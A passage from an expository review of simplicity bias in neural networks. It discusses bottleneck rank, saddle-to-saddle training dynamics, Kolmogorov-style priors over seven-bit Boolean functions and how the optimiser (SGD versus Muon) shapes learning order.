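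A penalty on large weights therefore makes a deep network favour functions of low rank, at least if training finds the best solution. This preference can be too strong, because any finite training set has a fit of bottleneck rank one. Such a fit projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then passes a jagged function through the required outputs. When the network is deep enough, the best solution has a rank of approximately one even if the true function has a higher rank. The jagged fit incurs a larger penalty as the dataset grows, which suggests that the network recovers the true rank at a range of intermediate depths.

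Neither rank can exceed the number of outputs. The functions on seven bits each have one output, so all the non-constant ones, including first-bit, majority, parity and a random table, have a bottleneck rank of one. The measure is informative only for networks with several outputs.

### Low-rank weights at the start of training

Jacot's result describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the start of training when the initial weights are very small. The weights are then close to a saddle at zero, a point where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Training stalls there until the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss.

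Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest direction out of the first saddle, the later layers are close to rank one. The largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows like ℓ^(1/4), so the factor doubles between layer 10 and layer 160. They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST digits. After it left the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in the last three.

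The early layers can have a higher rank. In one counterexample, a three-layer network is given eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with alternating labels. If all layers have rank one, the best escape speed is about 0.414. A first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5, and wide networks usually found this faster direction. The faster network responds to how far |x| exceeds |y|, where x and y are a point's coordinates. It depends on both input directions but combines them into a single number, so its function has a bottleneck rank of one and a two-dimensional input subspace.

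The theorem's constants are so large that, by a rough calculation for these eight points and a speed of 0.5, its bound is uninformative for any layer before about the 115,000th, although a deeper network might escape faster and so tighten it. The MNIST experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of ordinary depth. The theorem also covers only the first saddle, and it is a conjecture that the bottleneck rank then rises from one saddle to the next.

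## Is a simple function one with a short description?

Bottleneck rank gives every non-constant function on seven bits the same score. Description length distinguishes them, because one short sentence specifies first-bit, while a random table has no description much shorter than its 128 answers. On seven bits, networks with random weights compute compressible functions far more often than incompressible ones, and training seems to preserve this bias. But the compression score in these experiments also correlates with class imbalance and sensitivity, so the experiments don't establish that description length itself is what matters. For photographs, researchers have used a score closer to sensitivity.

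### From random programs to random weights

The idea comes from the coding theorem, which is about computers that run random programs. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so an output whose shortest program has K bits appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Many longer programs produce the same output, but Levin proved in 1974 that they raise this probability by at most a constant factor. The theorem assumes a computer that can run any program, which a neural network cannot do.

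In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker bound for simpler maps from inputs to outputs, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map. The weights play the part of the random program, and the table of answers is the output. The reasoning behind such a bound goes roughly like this:

1. A fixed program can describe the whole map. It reads a set of weights, runs the network on every input and lists the answers.
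2. If we round the weights to finite precision, the program can try all of them and work out the probability P(f) of each function.
3. Given these probabilities, a standard code assigns each function a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so probable functions get short code words.
4. The program and the code word together describe f, so the shortest description of f cannot be longer than the two combined.

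If c is the length of the program, then K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). Nobody can compute K(f), so in practice researchers use an estimate K̃(f) and two constants:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants depend on the network and on the estimate but not on the function.

The bound implies that a probable function must have a short description, but not that a function with a short description must be probable. For example, the five-bit function that returns 1 when the last two bits agree never turned up in 10^8 random networks. The bound also doesn't establish that a network is biased, because a network that computed all 2^128 tables with equal probability would satisfy it.

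*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) adds that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions for which it is large. Functions on seven bits are probably too small, because their tables have 128 bits and a program that builds and runs a neural network could easily be longer than that. The bound with c would then guarantee nothing, so the version with an estimate and fitted constants is an empirical claim at this size. That version has worked well for other maps, including one from RNA sequences to folded shapes and one that prices financial options, but theorists do not fully understand why.

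### Scoring a table of 128 answers

To estimate description length, Valle Pérez and colleagues list the 128 inputs in numerical order and write down the function's answers as one string. First-bit becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how repetitive the string is. The algorithm cuts the string from left to right into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. An earlier occurrence may overlap the word itself, so a long run of zeros counts as repetition. First-bit has three words: a single zero, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining 63 ones.

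The score is log₂(128) = 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Constant functions get 7 by definition. Working through the rule for the running examples gives these scores:

| Function | Words | Lempel-Ziv score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7 |
| First-bit | 3 | 21 |
| Second-bit (returns the second bit) | 4 | 28 |
| Majority | 10 | 70 |
| Parity | 13 | 91 |
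| Most complex of 10^8 random tables | 25.5 | 179 |

The highest score is 179, but writing out any table takes only 128 bits, so the score is not literally a number of bits. Dingle and colleagues roughly estimate the constant a by dividing the logarithm of the number of functions by the highest score, which here gives 128/179, or about 0.72. With that value, each additional word lowers the limit on a function's probability by a factor of about 32.

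First-bit and second-bit apply the same rule to different bits, but their scores differ because numerical order treats the bits differently. A shuffled order would make either string look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that simple orders have a negligible effect. A complicated order would also need a long description of its own, which is a good reason not to use one. The choice of order still matters when two scores are close.

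The algorithm also misses regularities that are not repetitions. It would score the digits of π as random, although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks could generalise on some targets with the maximum complexity score, if those targets came from random networks. They infer that the networks' bias favours some regularities that Lempel-Ziv complexity misses.

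### Weight scale as a dial on the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues first sampled random ReLU networks and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has probability

P = 1/(r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r)

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%, whereas a uniform choice among tables would give it about 3 × 10^(−39). If the law held for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. Even 10^10 draws provide little information about functions with probabilities below 10^(−10), so most of that range is extrapolation. High-probability functions all had low Lempel-Ziv scores.

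This doesn't show that the bias causes good generalisation, since some other property of the networks might be responsible. To test the bias, an experimenter needs to change its strength. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the first version of their 2025 paper. They used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and drew the weights from a bell curve, varying its standard deviation σ from 1 to 8. For each σ, they sampled 10^8 sets of weights and scored the resulting functions.

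With σ = 1, tanh networks had almost the same prior over functions as ReLU networks. As σ rose, the bias towards simple functions weakened. Large weights push a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where each layer makes the signals from similar inputs less alike. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, each of the 128 outputs is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all tables are equally likely. Changing σ has little effect on ReLU networks, consistent with the results in *Neural Redshift*.

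Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, with 1,000 random starts for each target function, and stopped each run once the network made no training errors. On simple targets, networks with σ = 8 made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs than networks with σ = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. Networks with σ = 1 most often found a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 usually found a more complex one.

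Another experiment excluded every solution whose complexity exceeded a limit. With 100 training inputs, 2^28 functions fitted the data, few enough to list. Choosing at random among those within the limit gave the fewest errors when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and the error rose roughly in proportion as the limit increased. Raising the limit further made little difference for the networks with σ = 1, because they rarely found the more complex functions. For those with σ = 8, the errors could be as large as for random choice.

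A complexity limit helps here because it leaves fewer candidate functions. Any other small set that contained the target would also help, even if the functions in it were complex. No learner does better than chance on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, so a bias towards compressible functions helps only when the targets are compressible.

Changing σ changes both the prior over functions and the point where gradient descent starts. Das and colleagues found in experiments that the starting point can affect generalisation in some training recipes, so the poor results at σ = 8 could come partly from a different path through training. A prediction that uses only the prior and the data would help to rule this out.

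### Simple functions compete with the number of complex ones

It is tempting to conclude from the bound that a random network will probably compute a simple function. This does not follow. A particular simple function can be far more probable than a particular complex one, but there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel:

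P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant

Mingard and colleagues found that P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, was nearly flat at σ = 1, so a random network was about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. At σ = 8, complex functions had nearly all the probability because there were so many more of them. Even then, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were each about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

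Fitting the training data turns a flat distribution into a preference for simple functions. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 and we draw random parameters until a network fits 64 training labels. The target always fits all 64 labels, while a typical function with a complexity near 128 fits them with probability 2^(−64). There are roughly 2^128 such complex functions. The table compares the weight of the target with the combined weight of the complex functions that fit by luck, for a full-strength bias and a bias half as strong. The weights are relative, so only the comparison within a row matters.

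| Bias | Weight of the target | Weight of lucky complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| P(f) proportional to 2^(−K) | 2^(−30) | 2^128 × 2^(−128) × 2^(−64) = 2^(−64) |
| P(f) proportional to 2^(−K/2) | 2^(−15) | 2^128 × 2^(−64) × 2^(−64) = 1 |

With the full bias, the target is 2^34 (about 17 billion) times as probable as all the complex functions combined. With the weaker bias, the complex functions combined are 2^15 (about 33,000) times as probable as the target, even though the target is 2^49 times as probable as any one of them. A learner with this weaker bias would therefore usually overfit.

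Real posteriors also include functions that nearly match the target. Mingard and colleagues approximate the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m training labels as (1 − ε)^m. With 64 labels, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs fits with a probability of about 0.61, and one that is wrong on ten fits with a probability of about 0.005. To predict how complex the trained network's function will be, they multiply P(K) by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five most accurate functions at each complexity:

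P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

The first factor comes from random weights and the second from the data, so the prediction uses no information about gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues compared it with networks trained from 1,000 random starts, for targets of low, medium and high complexity and for several sizes of training set. The predicted distributions captured the main pattern at both σ = 1 and σ = 8, and using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. This is the best evidence that the change in the prior, and not just a change in the path of training, accounts for the overfitting at σ = 8. The approximation is crude, though, and they justify it mainly by its success.

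### Does training resemble a random draw?

The prediction works only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling from the weights that fit the data would. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption for individual functions on seven-bit inputs. They trained networks many times on 118 of the 128 inputs and recorded how often each function came up. They estimated the probabilities under random weights with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide random network. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter.

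The test is narrow, since fixing 118 labels leaves only 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit each training set. Plain SGD could not reach zero training error, so the comparison used Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The agreement was good when the weights in the Gaussian process had a standard deviation of 10, but much worse when the standard deviation was 1.

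In a later study, published in 2021, Mingard and colleagues extended the comparison to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, using images of digits and clothing and a set of film reviews. They report that the probabilities again agreed "to 1st order". In these experiments, a "function" is the list of labels that a network gives to a particular set of examples, because no one can list its outputs for every possible input. Two networks that agree on those examples count as the same function even if they disagree elsewhere.

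Because the claim holds only to first order, the optimiser may still have smaller effects. Small training batches, for example, can improve accuracy on new data by up to five percentage points, and drawing weights at random can't reproduce this effect because it involves no batches. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the spread of the weights after training was an order of magnitude smaller than the spread they had assumed in their Gaussian processes. They suggest that SGD may favour broad, flat regions of low loss more than random sampling does, which would add to the bias in the prior. Infinitely wide networks also can't learn new internal features in the usual setup, so a comparison with a Gaussian process may miss the effects of feature learning.

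If trained networks tend to find simple solutions, and randomly sampled weights that fit the data would produce the same solutions equally often, then the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture and the distribution of weights, not from SGD. But agreement between training and random sampling would not by itself show that trained networks prefer simple functions. That requires measuring the complexity of the functions they learned. Mingard and colleagues did this directly in the seven-bit case, so the evidence there is much stronger than it is for larger networks.

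### Short descriptions or lopsided answers?

A table of outputs that is almost all zeros compresses well. A network could therefore score as simple just because it gives the same answer to nearly every input, even if it is not biased toward regular patterns.

A perceptron is a network with a single unit, which returns 1 if the weighted sum of its input bits is positive. In 2019 Mingard and colleagues studied a perceptron with no constant added to the sum, where each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the signs of the others. They proved that the number of inputs for which it returns 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of input bits.

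Two bits are enough to see why. Let the sizes of the weights be p for the first bit and q for the second, with p larger than q. The four combinations of signs are equally likely:

| Sign of first weight | Sign of second weight | Inputs that return 1 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

Each combination gives a different number of ones, so each number has a probability of 1/4. The proof shows that all numbers of ones are equally likely for any number of bits. On seven bits, the perceptron computes the function that always returns 0 with a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^(−128) for a random table. A perceptron can express only seven functions that return 1 on exactly one input, so each has an average probability of 1/896. It can express many more functions that return 1 on about half of the inputs,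 but the total probability for each number of ones is still 1/128, so each of these functions is less likely on average. The 2019 paper also proves that in infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

This result proves that the bias exists, which the coding argument does not. It also means that Lempel-Ziv complexity, when applied to random networks, partly measures class imbalance.

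The bias goes beyond class imbalance. Among functions that return 1 on exactly 64 inputs, random networks compute the last-bit function, whose truth table alternates between 0 and 1, much more often than the average function. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained networks using only target functions with 64 ones. The error on new inputs still varied widely and tended to be higher for targets with higher Lempel-Ziv scores. If only class imbalance mattered, the error would have been the same for all these targets.

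However, the strength of this remaining bias depends on how the experimenter draws the weights. The 2019 paper found it weaker in perceptrons with weights drawn evenly from an interval than in those with weights drawn from a bell curve, although both were equally biased towards lopsided functions. The coding argument gives no reason to expect this difference, because it relates a function's probability mainly to its complexity and only loosely to the details of the network.

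The experiment with balanced targets also leaves open whether compressibility is the right notion of simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that errors rose in the same way with a sensitivity-based score, which adds the share of single-bit flips that change the output to the share of two-bit flips that do. Their probability plots also looked similar whether they measured complexity by compression, by sensitivity or by the length of the shortest logical formula they could find. They treat this agreement as a sign that the result is robust, which is reasonable for the claim that random networks favour simple functions in some broad sense. But the experiment can't show which notion of simplicity the networks favour, because the different measures give similar results.

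### What the image experiments measured

Nobody can write out the full table of a network's answers for photographs, and the pixels have no natural equivalent of numerical order, so the researchers used the critical sample ratio instead. An input is critical if another input within a small distance gets a different label, and the ratio is the share of critical inputs in a sample. A high ratio means many samples lie close to a boundary between classes.

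For functions of bits, Valle Pérez and colleagues count an input as critical if flipping a single bit changes the output, so the ratio is the share of inputs with a sensitivity above zero. It can disagree sharply with description length:

| Function on seven bits | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|
| Returns 1 only when all seven bits are ones | 8/128, about 6% |
| Majority | 70/128, about 55% |
| Random function | about 99% |
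| First-bit | 100% |
| Parity | 100% |

First-bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input, so every input is critical. Its ratio of critical inputs is therefore the same as parity's and slightly higher than a random table's, even though one short phrase describes first-bit. The ratio also doesn't measure how many bit flips change the output at each input, whereas average sensitivity does.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio to study a four-layer convolutional network. They sampled 250 sets of random weights, recorded each network's labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process. Labellings with a lower ratio were more probable.

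Mingard and colleagues repeated the tanh experiment on images. They trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that larger starting weights or more layers made the networks less accurate on new images. On MNIST, larger weights also made random networks more likely to have a high critical sample ratio. When they randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, the networks more strongly biased towards simplicity lost some of their advantage, much as they had for complex targets on seven bits.

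The pattern matches the seven-bit results, but it is evidence about how often small changes to an image alter its label, and only weak evidence about how many bits it would take to describe the classifier. Mingard and colleagues say they knew of nobody who had compared complexity measures on these image datasets. They also could not calculate the likelihood term for such large systems, so they could not test the formula that had worked on seven bits on these datasets.

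Valle Pérez and colleagues have another result on images that needs no complexity measure. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights gives all m training images their correct labels. If a learner picks its function by a random draw among those that fit, then a theorem limits its expected error ε on new images:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The bound holds for all but a fraction δ of training sets. In the experiments, the classes of each dataset were split into two groups, and 10,000 images were used for training. For a convolutional network, the bound on the error was 13.4% on MNIST, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the measured error was 32.0%. By the formula, the MNIST bound implies that P is roughly e^(−1,400). Coin tosses would match all 10,000 training labels with a probability of 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,900).

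Random convolutional networks are thus vastly more likely than a coin toss to reproduce the real MNIST labels, and P fell steeply as Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones. The prior clearly favours real labels, but these are simpler than random ones by every notion of simplicity, so the comparison doesn't support description length over any other notion.

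## Is a simple pattern just one that is learned early?

Suppose a network learns first-bit after 100 training steps and majority after 300. If we call first-bit simpler because the network learned it first, then saying that the network learned the simpler function first only repeats the same fact. Several studies avoid this circularity by measuring simplicity independently of learning order, and they mostly find that gradient descent learns simple patterns before complex ones. But the order depends on the data, the starting weights and the optimiser, and a network may stop relying on a pattern that it learned first.

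### Scoring simplicity independently

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, use two scores for simplicity, one that depends on what is learned early and one that doesn't. For the first, they trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) from 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the inputs, the examples differed no more than chance would predict. Arpit and colleagues call the first group "easy" and conjecture that simple patterns explain them. The result shows that the order is reproducible, so it must come from the data or the architecture rather than the luck of one run. It can't show that networks learn simple patterns first, because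 early success is the only evidence that the examples are easy.

Their independent score is the critical sample ratio, the share of images with a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Networks trained on noise had a much higher ratio on held-out images than networks trained on real data. When the training data mixed real and random examples, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the random ones, and the ratio rose as it fitted them. The score depends on which images one measures. On the training images, the ratio rose and then fell, because training keeps pushing examples away from the decision boundary after the network classifies them correctly.

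Another approach is to compare the network with a simpler classifier. Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, use mutual information, I(F; Y), which is the number of bits that the network's answer F reveals about the label Y. If G is the simpler classifier's answer, the part of this information that G already supplies is

μ(F; G) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | G)

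Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the network and the simple classifier are each right 80% of the time. Each provides about 0.28 bits of information about the label. μ is also about 0.28 if they make exactly the same mistakes, but only about 0.10 if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure therefore distinguishes a network that behaves like the simple classifier from one that merely has the same accuracy.

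Kalimeris and colleagues conjecture that there is a series of increasingly complex classifiers, each of which explains nearly all of the network's performance up to some point in training. After that point, the network learns more than the classifier captures but retains what the two had in common. They tested this on a task that no linear classifier does well, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The simpler classifiers were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and they explained the larger network's behaviour much better than an arbitrary classifier of equal accuracy would. "Simple" here means learnable by a shallow network. This definition does not depend on when the larger network learns something, but it leaves open what makes a function easy for a shallow network to learn.

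### Statistics of a few pixels or words

Simplicity can also describe which statistics of the data a network uses. The average brightness of one pixel is a first-order statistic, and the covariance of two pixels, which measures whether they tend to be bright together, is second-order. Higher orders involve more pixels. On seven-bit strings, majority affects the first-order statistics, because any given bit is a one in 66% of the strings labelled 1 and in 34% of the others. For parity, every statistic of six or fewer bits is the same in both classes, so only a seventh-order statistic separates them.

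The "distributional simplicity bias" is a proposed tendency of networks to use low-order statistics first. Refinetti and colleagues tested for it in 2023 by training networks on a series of synthetic datasets, each matching more of the real data's statistics than the last. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on it.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They adjusted the pixels in images of one class to match the brightness distributions of another, so a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but with slightly different colours. Between roughly the 16th and 4,096th training steps, the networks tended to assign these images to the class whose pixel statistics they matched. The effect was strongest around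 step 512.

Researchers generated images that kept only the averages and covariances of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. The images generated from CIFAR-10 look nothing like its aeroplanes or frogs. Networks learned to classify these images early in training and then lost the ability, so their loss on the images fell and later rose.

In their theoretical argument, Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a Taylor series. Each term is a statistic of order k multiplied by a k-th derivative of the loss and a factor that shrinks like 1/k!. If the derivatives are moderate at the start of training, the low-order terms dominate. Belrose and colleagues offer this as motivation rather than proof, because training changes the derivatives.

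In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, and so on. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models on text generated from single-token and pair frequencies alone. The loss again fell and then rose, but later in training it fell below its earlier minimum because the models had learned to pick up patterns from the input text.

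Counting longer combinations of tokens directly is impractical because there are too many. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, therefore built "clones" of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each clone preserves only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. They made the clones with a simplified transformer. With n layers, it can capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one, two and three layers give limits of two, three and five tokens.

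They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real articles and tested it on the clones. Its losses on the different clones were similar for about 20 epochs. The loss on the low-order clones levelled off after about 60 epochs, while the loss on the high-order clones kept falling.

The steps are clearer in a smaller experiment by Rende and colleagues, who trained a three-layer version of the simplified transformer on generated sequences in which tokens interacted in groups of four. The loss levelled off at the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, levelled off again at the lowest value possible with three-token interactions, and then fell further. The third layer's weights changed first, then the second's, then the first's. The gradient equations for a two-layer version fit this order. If all its weights start at zero, the second layer learns while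 the first layer's weights stay at zero.

### Adding one unit at a time

The pauses in Rende and colleagues' experiment resemble a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which the weights move from one flat region of the loss to the next. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, connect this pattern to simplicity. For them, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few effective units:

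| Architecture | Unit | A simpler function has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Hidden unit | Lower rank |
| ReLU network | Hidden unit | Fewer kinks, where the slope changes |
| Convolutional network | Kernel (a small filter) | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads |

Measuring a function's simplicity by the smallest number of units that can express it is not circular, because that number does not depend on the training run. It does make simplicity depend on the architecture, since a function that needs one unit in one kind of network may need many in another.

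The argument has three steps:

1. Train a narrow network until its gradient is zero, then add a unit whose weights are all zero. For many architectures, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. This point is usually a saddle, because the extra unit could lower the loss but nothing pushes it to start.
2. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. A wide network in this state behaves like a narrower one.
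3. Real starting weights are not exactly zero or identical. But if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest, the network stays close to such a state, approaches the next saddle, pauses, and then leaves it by bringing in one more effective unit.

Zhang and colleagues prove the first two steps for a general class of networks, including deep ones. Their analysis of the third step covers two-layer networks and is partly heuristic.

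We can work through the third step in a linear network with one hidden layer. Suppose that two independent input directions predict the output, with strengths of 2 and 1. These strengths are the singular values of the matrix that records how inputs and outputs vary together. While all the weights are tiny, a weight along a direction of strength s grows like e^(st). Starting from 0.001, the first direction reaches size 1 when

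0.001 × e^(2t) = 1, so t = ln(1000) / 2 ≈ 3.45

At that time, the weight along the second direction is 0.001 × e^3.45 ≈ 0.032. The network multiplies the weights of its two layers, so the second direction contributes only about 0.032² ≈ 0.001 to the function. The first contributes 1, so the function is nearly rank one.

Growth slows as each direction approaches its target. Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2014, and Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate the solution. With a suitable unit of time, the contribution θ of a direction of strength s follows the two-layer case of Arora and colleagues' growth rate, with a pull of s − θ:

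dθ/dt = 2θ(s − θ)

In the example, the first direction reaches half its final contribution at time 3.6 and the second at 6.9. Between about 4.2 and 5.8, the first is more than 90% complete and the second less than 10%, so the loss hardly changes.

### Why one part grows first, and when the stages vanish

In the linear case, the data cause the stages. If the starting weights have size ε, the second direction has size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches 1. The separation disappears if the weights start larger or the strengths are closer together:

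| Starting weights | Strengths | Second direction when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 and 1 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 2 and 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

Every hidden unit turns toward the strongest direction, so the weights have low rank, but many units are active.

In other architectures, differences in the starting weights cause the stages. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, multiplies three sets of trainable weights, so a head with larger weights also grows at a faster relative rate. The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.001 reaches size 1 at time 999. A unit that starts 10% smaller, at 0.0009, has only reached about 0.009 by then, so the larger unit has gone from 1.11 times its size to 112 times. If growth were exponential, as in the linear case, the smaller unit would still be 10% smaller.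 The weights in linear attention therefore become sparse, with one head active and the rest near zero.

Under the two mechanisms, changes in the data and the width should have different effects, and simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed this. When all the strengths were equal, the linear network paused only once, near zero, and then learned all directions at once, skipping the solutions of intermediate rank. In linear attention, equal strengths shortened the pauses but did not remove them, because the heads still started with different weights. Adding units hardly affected the linear network but shortened the pauses in linear attention, since more random draws leave smaller gaps between the largest starting values.

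Larger random starting weights shortened the pauses in both architectures, though at moderate sizes the solutions still became more complex in roughly the same order. A network also has no intermediate solutions when one unit is enough for the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output. Tanh networks probably do not have these stages in general. Tanh is nearly linear close to zero, so the weights first line up along one direction. Once the weights grow, however, units that point the same way no longer act like a single unit.

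Even where the stages occur, a function that needs few units can take a long time to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study parity over k of D bits. Once the relevant bits are known, on the order of k units can express the function, however large D is. To discover which bits matter, a network needs hidden units that respond to the input in many different ways. In their idealised model, where the learner receives gradients with an error of up to τ, the number of different responses needed is about

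D^(k−1) τ²

up to logarithmic factors. With four relevant bits and fixed precision, doubling the input length multiplies the requirement by about eight. More precise gradients reduce it, so a learner can trade width for training time. Singh and colleagues do not analyse gradient descent itself, but their result shows why the number of units needed to express a function is a poor guide to how early a network learns it. Zhang and colleagues' claim is weaker and survives this objection, because it says only that a network in the staged regime adds units gradually.

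### Changing the optimiser

If learning order followed from simplicity alone, it would be the same for every optimiser. Muon, a popular optimiser for training language models, provides a test. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's nonzero singular values are roughly 1, which makes the steps in strong and weak directions about the same size.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon that uses exact singular values and no momentum. Simplified Muon removes both kinds of stage. In linear networks, it increases all directions at the same rate, without pausing at saddles. In linear attention, under additional assumptions about the starting weights, it trains all heads at once.

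The finishing order can even reverse. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, find that weaker directions finish first because their weights have less far to grow. In the example with strengths of 2 and 1, the weights must grow to √2 ≈ 1.41 for the stronger direction and 1 for the weaker, so at equal speed the weaker direction finishes first.

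Jacobs and Burkholz reply that this holds only when Muon computes each gradient from the whole training set. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and the noise restores information about the gradient's size. For a single direction, simplified Muon uses only the sign of the remaining error. Without noise, errors of 2 and 1 both give a step of +1. With noise of standard deviation 10 added to the error before its sign is taken, the average steps are about 0.16 and 0.08, so the larger error again produces a larger step on average.

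The equations in these papers give the following times for the running example. Each row has its own unit of time, so times can be compared only within a row.

| Training rule | Strength 2 half learned | Strength 1 half learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| Simplified Muon, full batch | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Simplified Muon, heavy batch noise | 1.25 | 1.76 |

Noise restores the order in which the network learns the two directions, but not the long pause between them. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge this for two-layer networks and show that the separation grows with depth. In their experiments, vision and language models trained with smaller batches also had internal representations of lower effective rank.

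But ordinary batch noise does not always restore the bias. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with batches on a task that linked seven input sources to seven output sources through one shared layer. SGD found a solution of rank about four, which matched the structure of the task, and gave correct answers for pairs of sources it had never seen together. Simplified Muon found a solution of much higher effective rank and failed on those pairs.

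Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved by 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3 at each step. On the unseen step of −2, the SGD-trained transformer did nearly as well as on the step of 2, while the Muon-trained one did badly. They say these toy tasks leave open what happens at larger scale.

The optimiser also changed which feature the trained network relied on more. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit, so both the handwriting and the pixel predicted the label. They tested a convolutional network on images where the two indicated different digits. The network followed the handwriting more often after training with SGD and the pixel more often after training with Muon.

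By most independent measures, the pixel is the simpler feature, since a single input number identifies each class, but SGD used the handwriting first. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by calling the handwriting the "stronger" feature, like the direction with the larger singular value. But they infer its strength from how the network behaves, which makes the explanation circular again. They also varied the pixel's brightness, which is a better test. With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images containing only the digit, and with a bright one Muon did better. This supports the idea that SGD first learns the feature with the stronger signal, whether or not that feature is simple by another measure.

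### Why the first pattern may not be the one a network relies on

In the linear example, gradient descent learns one direction well before the other, but the trained network uses both fully. Each direction determines a separate part of the output, so learning the first does not reduce the error on the second. The order would affect the final function only if training stopped early.

When two features predict the same label, the first one learned can reduce the error so far that little gradient remains for the second, as in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Learning a feature early can therefore favour later reliance on it, but doesn't guarantee it. In the bright-pixel experiment, the SGD-trained network at first got almost all its accuracy from the handwriting. Later in training, its accuracy on images without the pixel fell while its accuracy on images with both features stayed high, so it had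 come to rely partly on the pixel.

Kalimeris and colleagues report that SGD does not "forget" the simpler functions, whereas Belrose and colleagues' networks lost the ability to classify images from low-order statistics alone. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. On ordinary images, low-order statistics usually indicate the same class as the other features do, so a network can keep giving the same answers as a simple classifier after it has begun to use different features. Only images in which the features disagree, or in which one has been scrambled, can reveal the change.

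## Do the six notions rank the same functions alike?

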